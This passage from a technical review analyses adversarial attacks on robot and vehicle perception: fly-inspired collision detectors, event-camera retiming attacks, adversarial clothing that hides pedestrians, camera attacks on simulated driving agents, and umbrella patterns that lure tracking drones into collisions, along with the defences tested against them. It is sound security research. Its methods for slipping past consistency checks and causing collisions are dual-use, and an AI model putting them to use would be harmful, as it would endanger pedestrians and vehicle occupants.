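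At a contrast of 50%, FlyNet's limit corresponds to about 35 grey levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. At a contrast of 5%, fewer than three grey levels were enough. Random noise of the same strength never reversed the direction in 660 attempts. Overlaying stripes that moved the other way did reverse it, but they needed about twice the strength of the optimised pattern. Dhawan suggests that the optimisation mostly adds opposing motion at the most sensitive places, which fits the role of the correlation in the texture attack.

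### What made other networks more robust

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested several other networks on the collision task, each with its own decoder. They included two to test what the fly's wiring contributes. CTRNN has the same neurons, dynamics and connected cell types as FlyNet, but it has five times as many connections and learns them freely. They made sCTRNN by pruning CTRNN to FlyNet's number of connections and training it further. They also tested CNNs that receive 2, 5 or 10 frames at a time, and RAFT with 1, 6 or 12 refinement passes.

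The robustness score is the share of frames classified correctly, averaged over perturbation strengths from weak to strong, so 1 means no errors at any strength. One version of the attack limits the total change in the texture, and the other limits the change at any single point. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per inference, in billions.

| Network | Attack, total change limited | Attack, change per point limited | Random noise on texture | Operations (billions) |
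|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.379 | 0.569 | 0.989 | 0.186 |
| sCTRNN | 0.616 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.183 |
| CTRNN | 0.537 | 0.658 | 0.991 | 0.783 |
| CNN, 2 frames | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.931 | 78.8 |
| CNN, 5 frames | 0.320 | 0.584 | 0.992 | 75.6 |
| CNN, 10 frames | 0.448 | 0.605 | 0.993 | 71.7 |
| RAFT, 1 pass | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.993 | 9,029 |
| RAFT, 6 passes | 0.657 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 17,380 |
| RAFT, 12 passes | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.986 | 27,402 |

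The connectome did not make FlyNet robust. The two controls without the connectome's detailed wiring did better under almost every perturbation, and FlyNet was the weakest of the three under every adversarial attack. All three scored at least 0.87 on each of six common corruptions: texture noise, frame noise, photon noise, flicker, shaking and fog. Tested only on these corruptions, FlyNet would have looked nearly as good as CTRNN.

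The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the wiring, because sCTRNN has more than 1.5 million trainable parameters, compared with FlyNet's 734, and received additional training. Part of sCTRNN's advantage could come from these differences.

More frames helped the CNNs against all six common corruptions and most perturbations overall. FlyNet and the two related models benefit similarly from their dynamics, which smooth out disturbances that change from frame to frame. A texture that moves steadily with the object is not smoothed out, and the five-frame CNN did no better than the two-frame CNN under the two attacks in the table.

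Resistance to flicker depends at least as much on the form of the input and the training as on smoothing over time. From two frames, the ordinary RAFT with 12 passes scored only about 0.66 under flicker, but a RAFT trained on the same 721 coarse inputs that FlyNet receives scored 0.992 with six passes. In fog, the ordinary RAFT with six passes scored 0.997 and FlyNet about 0.88. FlyNet may have lost more in fog because a correlator multiplies two contrasts, so halving the contrast cuts its output to a quarter.

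The effect of recurrence is harder to judge. RAFT's score against both white-box attacks rose with the number of passes, but its score against black-box attacks and textures optimised on other networks did not change. In the version trained on coarse inputs, extra passes made little or no consistent difference even against white-box attacks.

One comparison suggests that the white-box scores overstate RAFT's robustness. With the change per point limited, textures optimised directly against the 12-pass version left it with a score of 0.793, while textures made to attack other networks lowered the score to 0.741. An attacker with full access could use those textures too, so the direct attack evidently did not find the worst case. The extra passes may have made the gradients harder to follow without making the network much safer.

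### Robustness and computation

RAFT with 12 passes uses about 147,000 times as many operations as FlyNet. Much of this gap comes from RAFT's larger input, since its images of 416 by 416 pixels contain 240 times as many values as FlyNet's 721 columns. The difference would still determine which network a robot the size of Colias could run.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues combined the two measures by dividing robustness by the logarithm of the number of operations. FlyNet then scores higher than every CNN and RAFT on common corruptions. But this score depends on the unit used to count operations. FlyNet uses 0.186 billion operations, so counting in billions makes the logarithm negative, and the efficiency score with it. The separate figures are more informative. They show that sCTRNN needs slightly less computation than FlyNet and resists the attacks better, so the savings come from having few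 connections, whatever their arrangement.

### From misclassified frames to collisions

The study covers one binary task and one trained instance of each network. Its error bars show how much the results vary between flights and attacks, but not between trained instances of the same network, and Dhawan's results suggest that variation between instances could be large. All the attacks in the table began with a black object on a collision course, so a decoder biased towards predicting collisions would score better, even if it would also make a robot brake for objects that were going to miss.

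The scores count individual frames, so they are hard to translate into crashes. At 100 frames a second, a robot that stops at the first confident warning might need only one correct frame early enough in the approach, while a robot that waits for several correct frames in a row could fail at a much lower error rate. Swerving would also change how the pattern moves across the robot's view, and might take the robot outside the conditions the attacker optimised the texture for. The researchers did not test the attack with the detector controlling the robot's movement. They also did not print a texture on a real object, where lighting, exposure and an unknown approach speed would all affect the correlation.

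## Attacks on event-camera perception

The fly model handles brightening and darkening in separate pathways. An event camera separates them in the sensor, since each event carries a plus or minus sign along with its position and time. An attacker can change the scene so that the sensor produces misleading events, or can edit the events after they leave the sensor. Some edits change only the timestamps of existing events.

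The studies below test networks that classify recordings or detect pedestrians. No robot or vehicle acts on their output, so the failures are misclassifications and detection errors rather than crashes.

### Ratios of brightness

*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.2 in simulation, meaning that a pixel sends an event whenever the natural logarithm of its brightness has changed by 0.2. The pixel therefore sends a positive event when its brightness rises by 22% and a negative one when it falls by 18%. If a bright edge raises the brightness from 100 to 150, the logarithm rises by ln(150/100) = 0.405, enough for two events. In half the light, the same edge raises the brightness from 50 to 75. The logarithm still rises by 0.405 and the pixel still sends two events, although the frame difference has halved from 50 to 25.

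A lamp that suddenly makes the whole scene 50% brighter triggers about two events at every pixel, even when the camera faces a blank wall. On a sensor of 304 by 240 pixels, that is nearly 146,000 events, while an edge 100 pixels tall triggers about 200 when it moves by one pixel. An attacker could therefore use a flash to hide real motion briefly, without knowing anything about the network.

### From events to network input

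Most networks need an input of fixed size, so software usually converts the stream first. A common method divides an interval from t₁ to t₂ into B bins and counts the events of each sign at each pixel in each bin. An event at time t goes into bin

⌊B (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten bins in 50 milliseconds, events at 21 and 24 milliseconds both go into bin 4, and the network cannot tell which came first.

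| Input | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Counts per bin | Number of events of each sign at each pixel | Order and exact times within a bin |
| Binary grid | Whether a bin contains any event | The number of events as well |
| Time surface | Time of the latest event at each pixel | All earlier events |
| Point set | Position and time of each event, often with its sign | Events left out when the software takes a sample |

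Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* that most neuromorphic processors accept only binary input, which is a reason to use binary grids even though they may seem wasteful. These processors run spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values.

### Two streams with the same counts

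Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, showed how an attacker can exploit a difference in time resolution between two components that process the same events. One component might recognise gestures from fine timing while another, which the paper calls the observer, checks coarse counts for signs of tampering.

Suppose an edge moves to the right and crosses two neighbouring pixels, triggering one positive event at each. The observer counts events in 40-millisecond windows, and the recogniser uses 10-millisecond bins. The attacker swaps the two events' timestamps.

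| Stream and pixel | 0–10 ms | 10–20 ms | 20–30 ms | 30–40 ms | Count in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retimed, left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retimed, right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The edge now moves to the left in the fine bins. The observer's counts are the same for both streams, so no detector that receives only these counts can distinguish the streams. This holds for any number of timestamp changes, as long as each event keeps its pixel and sign and stays within its window.

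If a window contains S fine bins, the attacker only has to keep the sum of their counts the same, which leaves S − 1 of the S dimensions free. Dipu and colleagues mostly used eight bins per window, so the observer cannot detect changes in seven of the eight dimensions. The attacker can use only part of this space, because event counts must be whole numbers and cannot fall below zero.

Null is a white-box attack that computes the gradient G of the recogniser's error with respect to the event count in each fine bin. Moving an event from bin s to bin s′ should raise the error by about G(s′) − G(s), so the attack picks the moves with the largest predicted increases, recomputing the gradient a few times as it proceeds.

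### How often retiming works

The table gives the share of initially correctly classified recordings that the network misclassified after Null moved up to 10% of their events. The figures in brackets are for moving randomly chosen events by the same or similar amounts.

| Recordings | Spiking network | Spiking residual network | Transformer | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS Gesture | 81.6% (0.6%) | 34.1% (0.8%) | 51.0% (1.1%) | 98.7% (2.2%) |
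| CIFAR10-DVS | 93.4% (8.6%) | 65.0% (2.1%) | 86.0% (5.1%) | 99.0% (22.0%) |
| N-Caltech101 | 44.5% (1.7%) | 36.2% (1.3%) | 70.7% (2.3%) | 89.5% (8.8%) |
| DailyDVS-200 | 84.3% (9.8%) | 34.2% (9.3%) | 98.3% (13.6%) | 98.9% (16.2%) |

DVS Gesture contains hand and arm gestures and DailyDVS-200 contains everyday actions, while the other two datasets are event versions of image datasets. The GRU, a network that reads the time bins in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, was the most vulnerable on every dataset. The random moves did far less harm, so the damage depends on which events the attacker picks. A test with random timing noise would have missed the weakness.

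The networks for DailyDVS-200 recognised only 14% to 34% of unattacked recordings. But an MVFNet variant with a higher accuracy of 50.2% also failed when attacked, misclassifying 99.3% of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the networks classified almost perfectly without an attack, Null succeeded against the GRU in 61% of cases and against the other three networks in less than 5%.

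A second search method, based on projected gradient descent, reached 84.5% on DVS Gesture against the spiking network, compared with 81.6% for Null. The vulnerability therefore does not depend on one particular optimiser.

The shifts are long for a sensor that records time in microseconds. On DVS Gesture, Null moved events by 180 milliseconds on average in one run. Limiting each move to one fine bin, about 42 milliseconds, lowered its success rate against the spiking network from 76% to 35% but left it at 99% against the GRU. On N-MNIST, where a bin lasts 2 milliseconds, one-bin moves still fooled the GRU in 48% of cases.

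### An invisible attack and an undetected one

Dipu and colleagues also used DVS Gesture to compare Null with four other attacks on the spiking network. One is by Lun and colleagues, and another is from *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A third, by Yanmeng Yao and colleagues, edits raw events, and the fourth moves events in time regardless of the observer's windows. Dipu's team calibrated a detector on clean recordings to give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A detector score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than chance at ranking attacked recordings above clean ones. The figures come from one training run.

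| Attack | Success | Change in coarse counts | Detector score | Success without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 74.9% | 0% | 0.49 | 73.6% |
| Lun and colleagues | 40.6% | 1.0% | 0.49 | 40.6% |
| Unrestricted retiming | 94.6% | 19.4% | 0.51 | 92.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 100% | 19.8% | 0.43 | 98.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | 64.0% | 52.3% | 0.93 | 35.6% |

Moving an event into another window lowers one count and raises another, so moving 10% of the events can change the counts by at most 20%. The two retiming attacks that ignored the windows came close to this maximum, so nearly every event they moved crossed a boundary, yet the detector missed them. Null's exact invisibility gave the attacker no practical advantage in this test, and the attack by Yu and colleagues succeeded undetected more often. However, a better detector using the same counts might catch their attack but could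 never catch Null.

To detect Null, the observer has to change the time windows used to count events. In the two-pixel example, moving the window boundaries by 20 milliseconds puts the two events into different windows and exposes the swap. On DVS Gesture, shifting the windows by half their width revealed changes of 13.7% in the counts, and halving the width revealed changes of 14.4%.

An attacker who knows about the extra windows can try to satisfy them all. Dipu and colleagues tested this by re-optimising the attack with each set of windows in place. Each extra set adds one condition per eight bins, so the blind share of the dimensions fell from 87.5% to 75% and then to 62.5%. Null's success against the spiking network fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2%. Its success against the GRU stayed near its maximum, so how well this defence works depends heavily on the network.

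Random window widths make attacks harder to plan. About 97.5% of random schedules exposed Null's changes on DVS Gesture, but the attack was not adapted to them. In a separate simulation with a periodic change in the event rate, a detector that took the random widths into account scored 0.97 to 0.999, while one that ignored them stayed at chance. The simulation also suggests that not every regular flicker does much harm. A periodic change that completes whole cycles within each window does not show in the event counts, but it lowered a spiking network's accuracy only from 96.9% to 96.5%, whereas an optimised change that was just as well hidden lowered it to 0.3%.

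A network that uses only the coarse counts is immune to Null, because Null does not change those counts. On DVS Gesture, such a network recognised 93.8% of clean recordings, as many as the best network with fine timing. For slow gestures, coarse counting would therefore have blocked this attack without reducing accuracy on clean recordings. It would slow a fast drone's reactions, however, and it does not stop an attacker who moves events between windows. On CIFAR10-DVS, unrestricted retiming changed 28% to 44% of the coarse network's predictions, even though the attack was optimised against other networks.

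### Moving events between bins

Yu and colleagues attacked spiking networks that receive each recording divided into only ten time bins. Their attack has to change the binned input, but it does not change the total number of events at each pixel.

A typical spiking neuron adds up its inputs in a voltage that leaks away over time. It fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose half the voltage remains after each time step, the threshold is 1, and two inputs of 0.7 arrive in successive steps. The voltage reaches 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. If the second input arrives one step later, the voltage reaches 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875 and the neuron does not fire. Moving a single event in time can thus change what later layers receive.

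The attacker has full access to the network but may not add, delete or merge events. Yu and colleagues limited either the distance each event moves, the sum of all the distances, or the number of events that move. The table gives success rates on DVS Gesture for VGGSNN, one of the three networks they tested on these recordings.

| Limit on the attack | Binary grid | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each event moves by at most one bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
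| All moves add up to at most 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| At most 4,000 events move | 98.9% | 67.4% |

The 4,000 events are only 2.45% of the total. According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time with fewer than 2% of events moved. With 2,000 moves on the binary grid, however, it reached that rate against only one of the three networks (90.9%), and its success rates against the other two were 87.2% and 67.9%.

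Networks given event counts were consistently harder to attack than those given binary grids, although both were about equally accurate on clean recordings. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because moving an event switches a binary entry fully on or off, whereas counts give the network a smoother signal. Neuromorphic chips that accept only binary input cannot use counts to gain this robustness.

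Finer bins can make attacks less effective when the number of moves is limited. Moving 4,000 events on the binary grid succeeded in 98.9% of cases with ten bins, but in only 13.3% with 40. Finer bins brought no such benefit when the limit applied to how far each event could move. With 20 bins, moving events by at most one bin still succeeded in 93.8% of cases.

Lun and colleagues report in their abstract that their own attack, which switches entries of the binary frames on or off, achieved 82% success on CIFAR10-DVS after changing 0.24% of the pixels. The 0.24% is a share of all pixels, including the many that contain no event, so it is not comparable with the 2.45%.

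### Retraining and filtering

Yu and colleagues tried to defend VGGSNN by training it on retimed recordings, then attacked the retrained network. The version with counts was 54.5% accurate under attack when all moves were limited to 8,000 bins in total. The ordinary network would have kept about 43% accuracy, judging from its success and failure rates. Retraining therefore added about 12 points under attack, but accuracy on clean recordings fell by 26 points, from 94.8% to 68.8%. The binary version did much worse, with 48.3% on clean recordings and 6.3% under attack.

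They also tested the binary version with three filters that smooth events in space, smooth them in time, or suppress events that follow too soon after another at the same pixel. Moderate filtering lowered clean accuracy by tens of percentage points and hardly reduced the attack's success. Only extreme filtering stopped the attack, but it also made the network useless on clean recordings. Since the filters failed, it matters little whether the attacker adapted to them.

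### The problem of editing a live stream

The size of the shifts is evidence against Yu and colleagues' claim that retiming is realistic because event cameras have some timing noise of their own. When Dipu and colleagues ran the method on DVS Gesture, the average shift was 277 milliseconds. Their figures imply that a gesture recording lasts nearly seven seconds. If ten equal bins cover it, an event has to move by about a third of a second on average to reach the next bin.

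Both attacks edit finished recordings. In a live system, the attacker would have to sit between the sensor and the network, for instance in compromised driver software. From there, the attacker could delay an event but could not report it before it happened. Yet Yu and colleagues found that their attack tends to delay positive events and advance negative ones. To advance an event, a live attacker would have to hold back the whole stream, which would make a drone react late. On the gesture recordings, one of Null's windows lasts about a third of a second. Using a clock inside the sensor to check how long events take to arrive might therefore expose a live attack that does not show up in the counts. None of these studies tested such a check.

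### Events as points in space and time

ST-ADV, an attack described by Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, can move events sideways as well as in time. It targets networks that take each event as a point with coordinates x, y and t. The attack keeps the number and signs of the events and needs the network's gradients. It minimises

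loss = (lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one) + λ × (distance from the original points)

where the first term cannot fall below zero. A search over λ looks for the smallest change that still causes an error. Each event's displacement also includes a weighted average of its neighbours' displacements, so that nearby events tend to move together.

ST-ADV succeeded on every recording, for three networks and three datasets. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on at least 99.7%, so the improvement is mainly that ST-ADV moves the events less. Against PointNet++ on DVS Gesture, its total displacement was about half that of Carlini-Wagner (0.35 versus 0.69 in the network's coordinates). EventMamba was harder to fool, and ST-ADV reduced the displacement by only a tenth. The average time shift was 1.4% of the stream's duration for EventMamba, compared with 0.06% for the simple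 network PointNet.

The coordinates can take any value in the valid range, including positions between pixels, which a real sensor cannot report, so Ren and colleagues do not claim that the attack is physically possible. Rounding the positions to whole pixels might undo some of the smallest changes.

Three defences were tested on EventMamba. Outlier removal deletes points that lie far from their neighbours, random sampling drops points at random, and DUP-Net is designed to remove the noise and restore the original shape. The table gives the attack's success rate.

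| Recordings | No defence | Outlier removal | Random sampling | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS Gesture | 100% | 61.9% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| N-Caltech101 | 100% | 37.1% | 16.4% | 31.5% |
| N-MNIST | 100% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 46.9% |

These results probably overstate how well the defences work. The paper describes no attack designed with the defences in mind, and an attacker who knew that the system drops points at random could optimise over many random samples at once. The paper also doesn't report the defended network's accuracy on clean recordings, so some of the remaining errors may come from the defence itself.

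### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

An attacker who controls only the scene can choose what moves in front of the camera but cannot edit time stamps. Lin and colleagues studied clothing that makes an event-based detector miss the person wearing it. A person walking in plain clothes triggers events mainly at the body's outline and folds in the fabric. A high-contrast pattern adds events all over the body, so the event stream no longer resembles those of pedestrians in the training data.

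Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulation. The researchers rendered a walking human figure, converted the video into events, and used the gradients of the detector, RVT, to optimise a black-and-white pattern. RVT had been trained on real driving recordings, and the researchers did not modify it. The table gives results for simulated pedestrians, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25. Average precision is a standard measure of detection quality, and the best score is 100%.

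| Clothing | Average precision | Sequences with the pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Black | 43.8% | 3.7% |
| Random pattern | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Best optimised pattern | 5.7% | 63.1% |

The random pattern did little more than plain black, so contrast alone does not hide a pedestrian. The share of missed pedestrians also depends strongly on the detector's confidence threshold. The best pattern hid the pedestrian in 29.8% of sequences at a threshold of 0.1, but in only 1.4% at 0.01. The detector still responded weakly to the pedestrian. A car that acted on weak responses would miss fewer people but brake for more false alarms.

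Lin and colleagues also made real clothing with the optimised pattern. They report that it significantly degraded detection, and they show an example in which the detector misses a moving person wearing it but detects a pedestrian in normal clothes. The attack can therefore work with real fabric and a real sensor. The 63.1% figure comes from simulation and does not measure how often the detector would miss people on the street.

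The real rate could differ from the simulated one, partly because the simulation used a fixed threshold of 0.2, while real thresholds vary. If one patch of cloth reflects 16 times as much light as the next, the boundary between them triggers 13 events at a pixel with a threshold of 0.2 but only nine at a pixel with a threshold of 0.3. Dimmer light should not weaken the pattern much until noise takes over, because the ratio between the patches stays the same. Event cameras are attractive at night because they respond to such ratios, and this would also help the attacker.

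Attacks optimised on a computer may not work against a real event camera. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) examines this for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a particular trigger later makes the model give a wrong answer. It compares digital triggers with physical copies recorded by an event camera.

Lin and colleagues propose more robust detection algorithms and additional sensors as defences. A LiDAR would measure the distance to a person regardless of the pattern on their clothes. An ordinary camera would be a less reliable defence, since an attacker could optimise one pattern to fool both cameras.

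## Attacks on driving agents and tracking drones in closed loop

A pedestrian detector running on recordings can miss a person without harming anyone. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot and vehicle safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a perception model that is harmless by itself can become hazardous once it controls motors and brakes.

The danger of an error depends partly on how long it lasts and what it makes the machine do. A car at 36 km/h travels half a metre between frames if its camera takes 20 images a second. If the car overlooks the vehicle ahead in one frame, it brakes half a metre late, and if it overlooks it for a full second, the delay grows to ten metres. Seeing an obstacle that isn't there makes the car stop, which is usually safer than braking late.

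### Three attacks on a car's cameras

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both are neural networks that combine camera images with LiDAR measurements to plan a path, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Interfuser also has a safety controller that can restrict these actions. The attacks were black-box and changed only the camera images, and the attacker could not query the agent.

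Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The researchers imitated it with a blur filter. SNAL ("Steal Now, Attack Later") is a digital attack that adds faint traces of nonexistent objects, changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 grey levels. ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image, and the researchers simulated it at three strengths.

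Each agent drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic, making 20 decisions a second. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. One collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.2. Interfuser committed no infractions but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

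The table gives the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
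| Strips, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Strips, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Strips, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Blurring every frame did the most harm overall. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, while Interfuser spent 45% of its drive outside its lane and got stuck after 9% of the route. A near-zero score can result from infractions or from lack of progress. Under the strongest strips, Transfuser scored almost as low because it stopped after about three metres, though it committed no infractions.

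Scores fell by up to 99% in the worst cases, as the abstract claims, but the other results are erratic. In five of the 36 attacked runs, the agent matched or beat its score without an attack. Each score seems to come from a single run, since the infraction counts are whole numbers and account for the penalties. CARLA is partly random, and Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one control action can alter how surrounding traffic behaves. Many of the differences in the table amount to one collision more or less, so they may be due to chance.

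The evidence that occasional bad frames matter is somewhat stronger. When the attack altered every eleventh frame, about twice a second, 11 of the 12 runs included an infraction, while neither of the two unattacked runs did. If the attacks had no effect, there would be a 3% chance that both unattacked runs were among the three without infractions.

### What a motion signal would make of the blur

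Sahu and colleagues do not list difference images or optical flow among the agents' inputs. Their results show that bad images can cause collisions even when the LiDAR works, but they do not show how an agent that relies on motion would perform.

Intermittent blur might do more harm than constant blur to an agent that sees only frame differences, the opposite of what happened to Transfuser. Suppose a sharp edge separates areas of 100 and 200 grey levels, and the attack spreads it evenly over ten pixels in one frame. A pixel just on the bright side drops from 200 to 160, giving a frame difference of −40 although nothing has moved. The next sharp frame gives +40. Blurring every fourth frame would therefore corrupt a quarter of the images but half of the frame differences. Constant blur would create no false motion at a stationary edge and would only weaken the signal from real motion.

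### Looking for inconsistent images

The researchers also built a detector, named AD2 like the paper. It receives images taken at two successive moments by the left, centre and right cameras, whose fields of view overlap. A small network condenses each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares images across the three cameras, another compares them across the two moments, and a final layer classifies the current images as clean or as showing one of the three attacks.

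On 4,450 test examples from a route not used in training, AD2 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. Only 1,780 of those examples were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 decisions a second. CyberDet, an earlier detector, had an overall accuracy of 98.1% but mistook 2.5% of clean examples for attacks, which at that speed is one false alarm every two seconds. AD2 is also smaller, with 1.1 million parameters to CyberDet's 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per example.

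It is less clear that AD2 works by detecting inconsistency. In its training data, a clean frame followed by an attacked one is labelled an attack, and an attacked frame followed by a clean one is labelled clean. The mismatch between the frames is equally large in both cases, so its size can't distinguish them. The network may instead have learned what blur, ghost objects and strips look like. The paper doesn't test AD2 with either comparison removed, which would have settled the question.

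AD2 was trained and tested on the same three attacks. A method that looks for unusual images without learning specific attacks partly separated the blurred images from the clean ones, but it did not separate the other two kinds. AD2 might therefore miss a new attack.

Sahu and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. They argue that adapting the acoustic or electromagnetic attack would require very precise signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This is plausible for physical attacks, but it does not apply to SNAL, whose attacker already controls the pixel values. They also did not connect the detector to the driving agents. They suggest that the car make a safe stop when the detector raises an alarm, which would prevent some collisions but would also let an attacker stop the car at will.

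### How a slow change passes the check

A check that compares successive frames has to allow for real motion. At 20 frames a second, a vehicle 10 metres ahead that is getting closer at 5 m/s grows in the image by about 2.5% per frame, so a check that raised an alarm at such changes would be useless in traffic.

Suppose an attacker makes the vehicle appear to shrink by 2% per frame. Each step looks like ordinary motion, but after 35 frames (less than two seconds) the vehicle appears half its true size. A system that judges distance by size would estimate that it is twice as far away as it really is. More generally, if a check tolerates a change of θ per frame, the total error after n frames can reach nθ without triggering an alarm.

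Comparing overlapping cameras helps when an attack affects only one of them or affects each differently. It helps less against a printed object in the scene, which both cameras see from the correct angles. An independent distance measurement is a better check on slow drift, as it is for a drone's optical flow.

### A drone that judges distance by size

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a physical attack of this gradual kind on drones that follow a chosen person. A tracking network stores a picture of the person at the start, searches each new frame for the best match and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box centred and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

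A person of height s at distance Z appears with a height of

p = f s / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. The drone tries to keep p at its starting value, f s / Z₀. If the tracker reports a box that is only r times the correct height, the drone moves until r f s / Z = f s / Z₀, which gives

Z = r Z₀

With r = 0.6, a drone that started 10 metres away settles at 6 metres, while its software measures a constant distance. Similarly, a drone can drift with light moving across the ground while its software measures a perfect hover. Xie and colleagues derive the same relation with an extra factor for the size of the printed object.

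This attack is relevant because the controller acts on changes in apparent size. It responds to shrinking, the opposite of looming, as if the tracked object were moving away. The tracker matches appearance and computes no optical flow, so the attack does not target a motion estimate.

The formula also shows why the closed loop matters. If r stays constant, the drone comes closer and then stops. It collides only if the error grows as it approaches, so the attack has to work over a range of distances. A test on separate recorded frames does not show whether it will.

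### Hand-carried trials and real flights

The attacker in these experiments held an umbrella with a printed pattern towards the drone. Xie and colleagues first tested four tracking networks whose internals they knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it. The experimenter started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and walked towards the target until the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size.

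The drone ended up within 9 metres in every trial, but some trials started closer than that, so the results at half a metre, close enough for a collision, are more informative. Ordinary adversarial patterns never drew the drone that close, but patterns optimised for the whole approach did in every trial with the two trackers the researchers tested them on.

They then flew three commercial drones without access to their software, ten times each.

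| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

These flights provide some of the strongest closed-loop evidence in this report, because real products flew towards a real object. With only ten flights per drone, the exact rates are uncertain, and the DJI Neo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. But a recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen supports the explanation. The tracking box shrank onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone then flew forward at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, so covering the person with a patterned umbrella was not enough by itself. The researchers suspect that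 the two lighter drones lack checks on the tracker's output that the Mini 4 Pro has. They reported the problem to the manufacturers before publication.

Results on recorded video would have understated the risk. The successful pattern scored only 18.2% on average on trackers other than the one it was made for. This score averages the success rate over a range of thresholds, some of them strict, but even a modest reduction in box size moves the drone. The test measures the reduction by area, and halving the area reduces the height to 71%, so the drone would stop at 71% of its original distance, not at half of it as the paper says.

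### Consistency checks against an attacker who knows them

Xie and colleagues also tested three existing defences against defence-aware versions of their attack. PercepGuard checks whether the last ten boxes change in size and position as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate person detector and checks the person's pose over time. VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own movement. The table gives the average alarm rates on recorded video for PercepGuard and VOGUES.

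| Defence | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | Ordinary attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected most instances of the ordinary attack but almost none of the defence-aware one. This is direct evidence that an attack can pass a check on consistency over time. Evading the check only slightly weakened the attack on the tracker MixFormer, lowering its score on recorded video from 78.7% to 76.8%.

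The result for VOGUES is more ambiguous. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, so a drone that stopped at the first alarm might well escape. But it raised alarms even more often at a plain umbrella, so the same drone could not reliably follow anyone who opened one.

VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any setting, even those at which normal tracking triggered one. The drone approached smoothly, so its movement showed no sign of the attack. This test used a simulator and only one attack sequence of about 130 frames, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

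Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or mathematically guaranteed protection for this kind of tracker. One method cleans each frame before tracking, but they consider it too slow for a drone in flight because processing delays make the drone more likely to lose its target.

A motion signal could help here, though they did not test one. When a drone flies at 5 m/s towards a person 12 metres away, the person's image should grow by about 42% a second. If the tracker's box stays constant or shrinks while the surrounding image expands, one of the two signals is wrong. A separate distance sensor with a fixed minimum distance could prevent the collision, though it would not stop the initial approach.

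### Attacking what an agent has already seen

An agent in a building chooses its own path, so an attacker cannot know in advance what it will see. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to address this problem. Its simulated agents had to move through a house and answer questions such as which room contains a chessboard.

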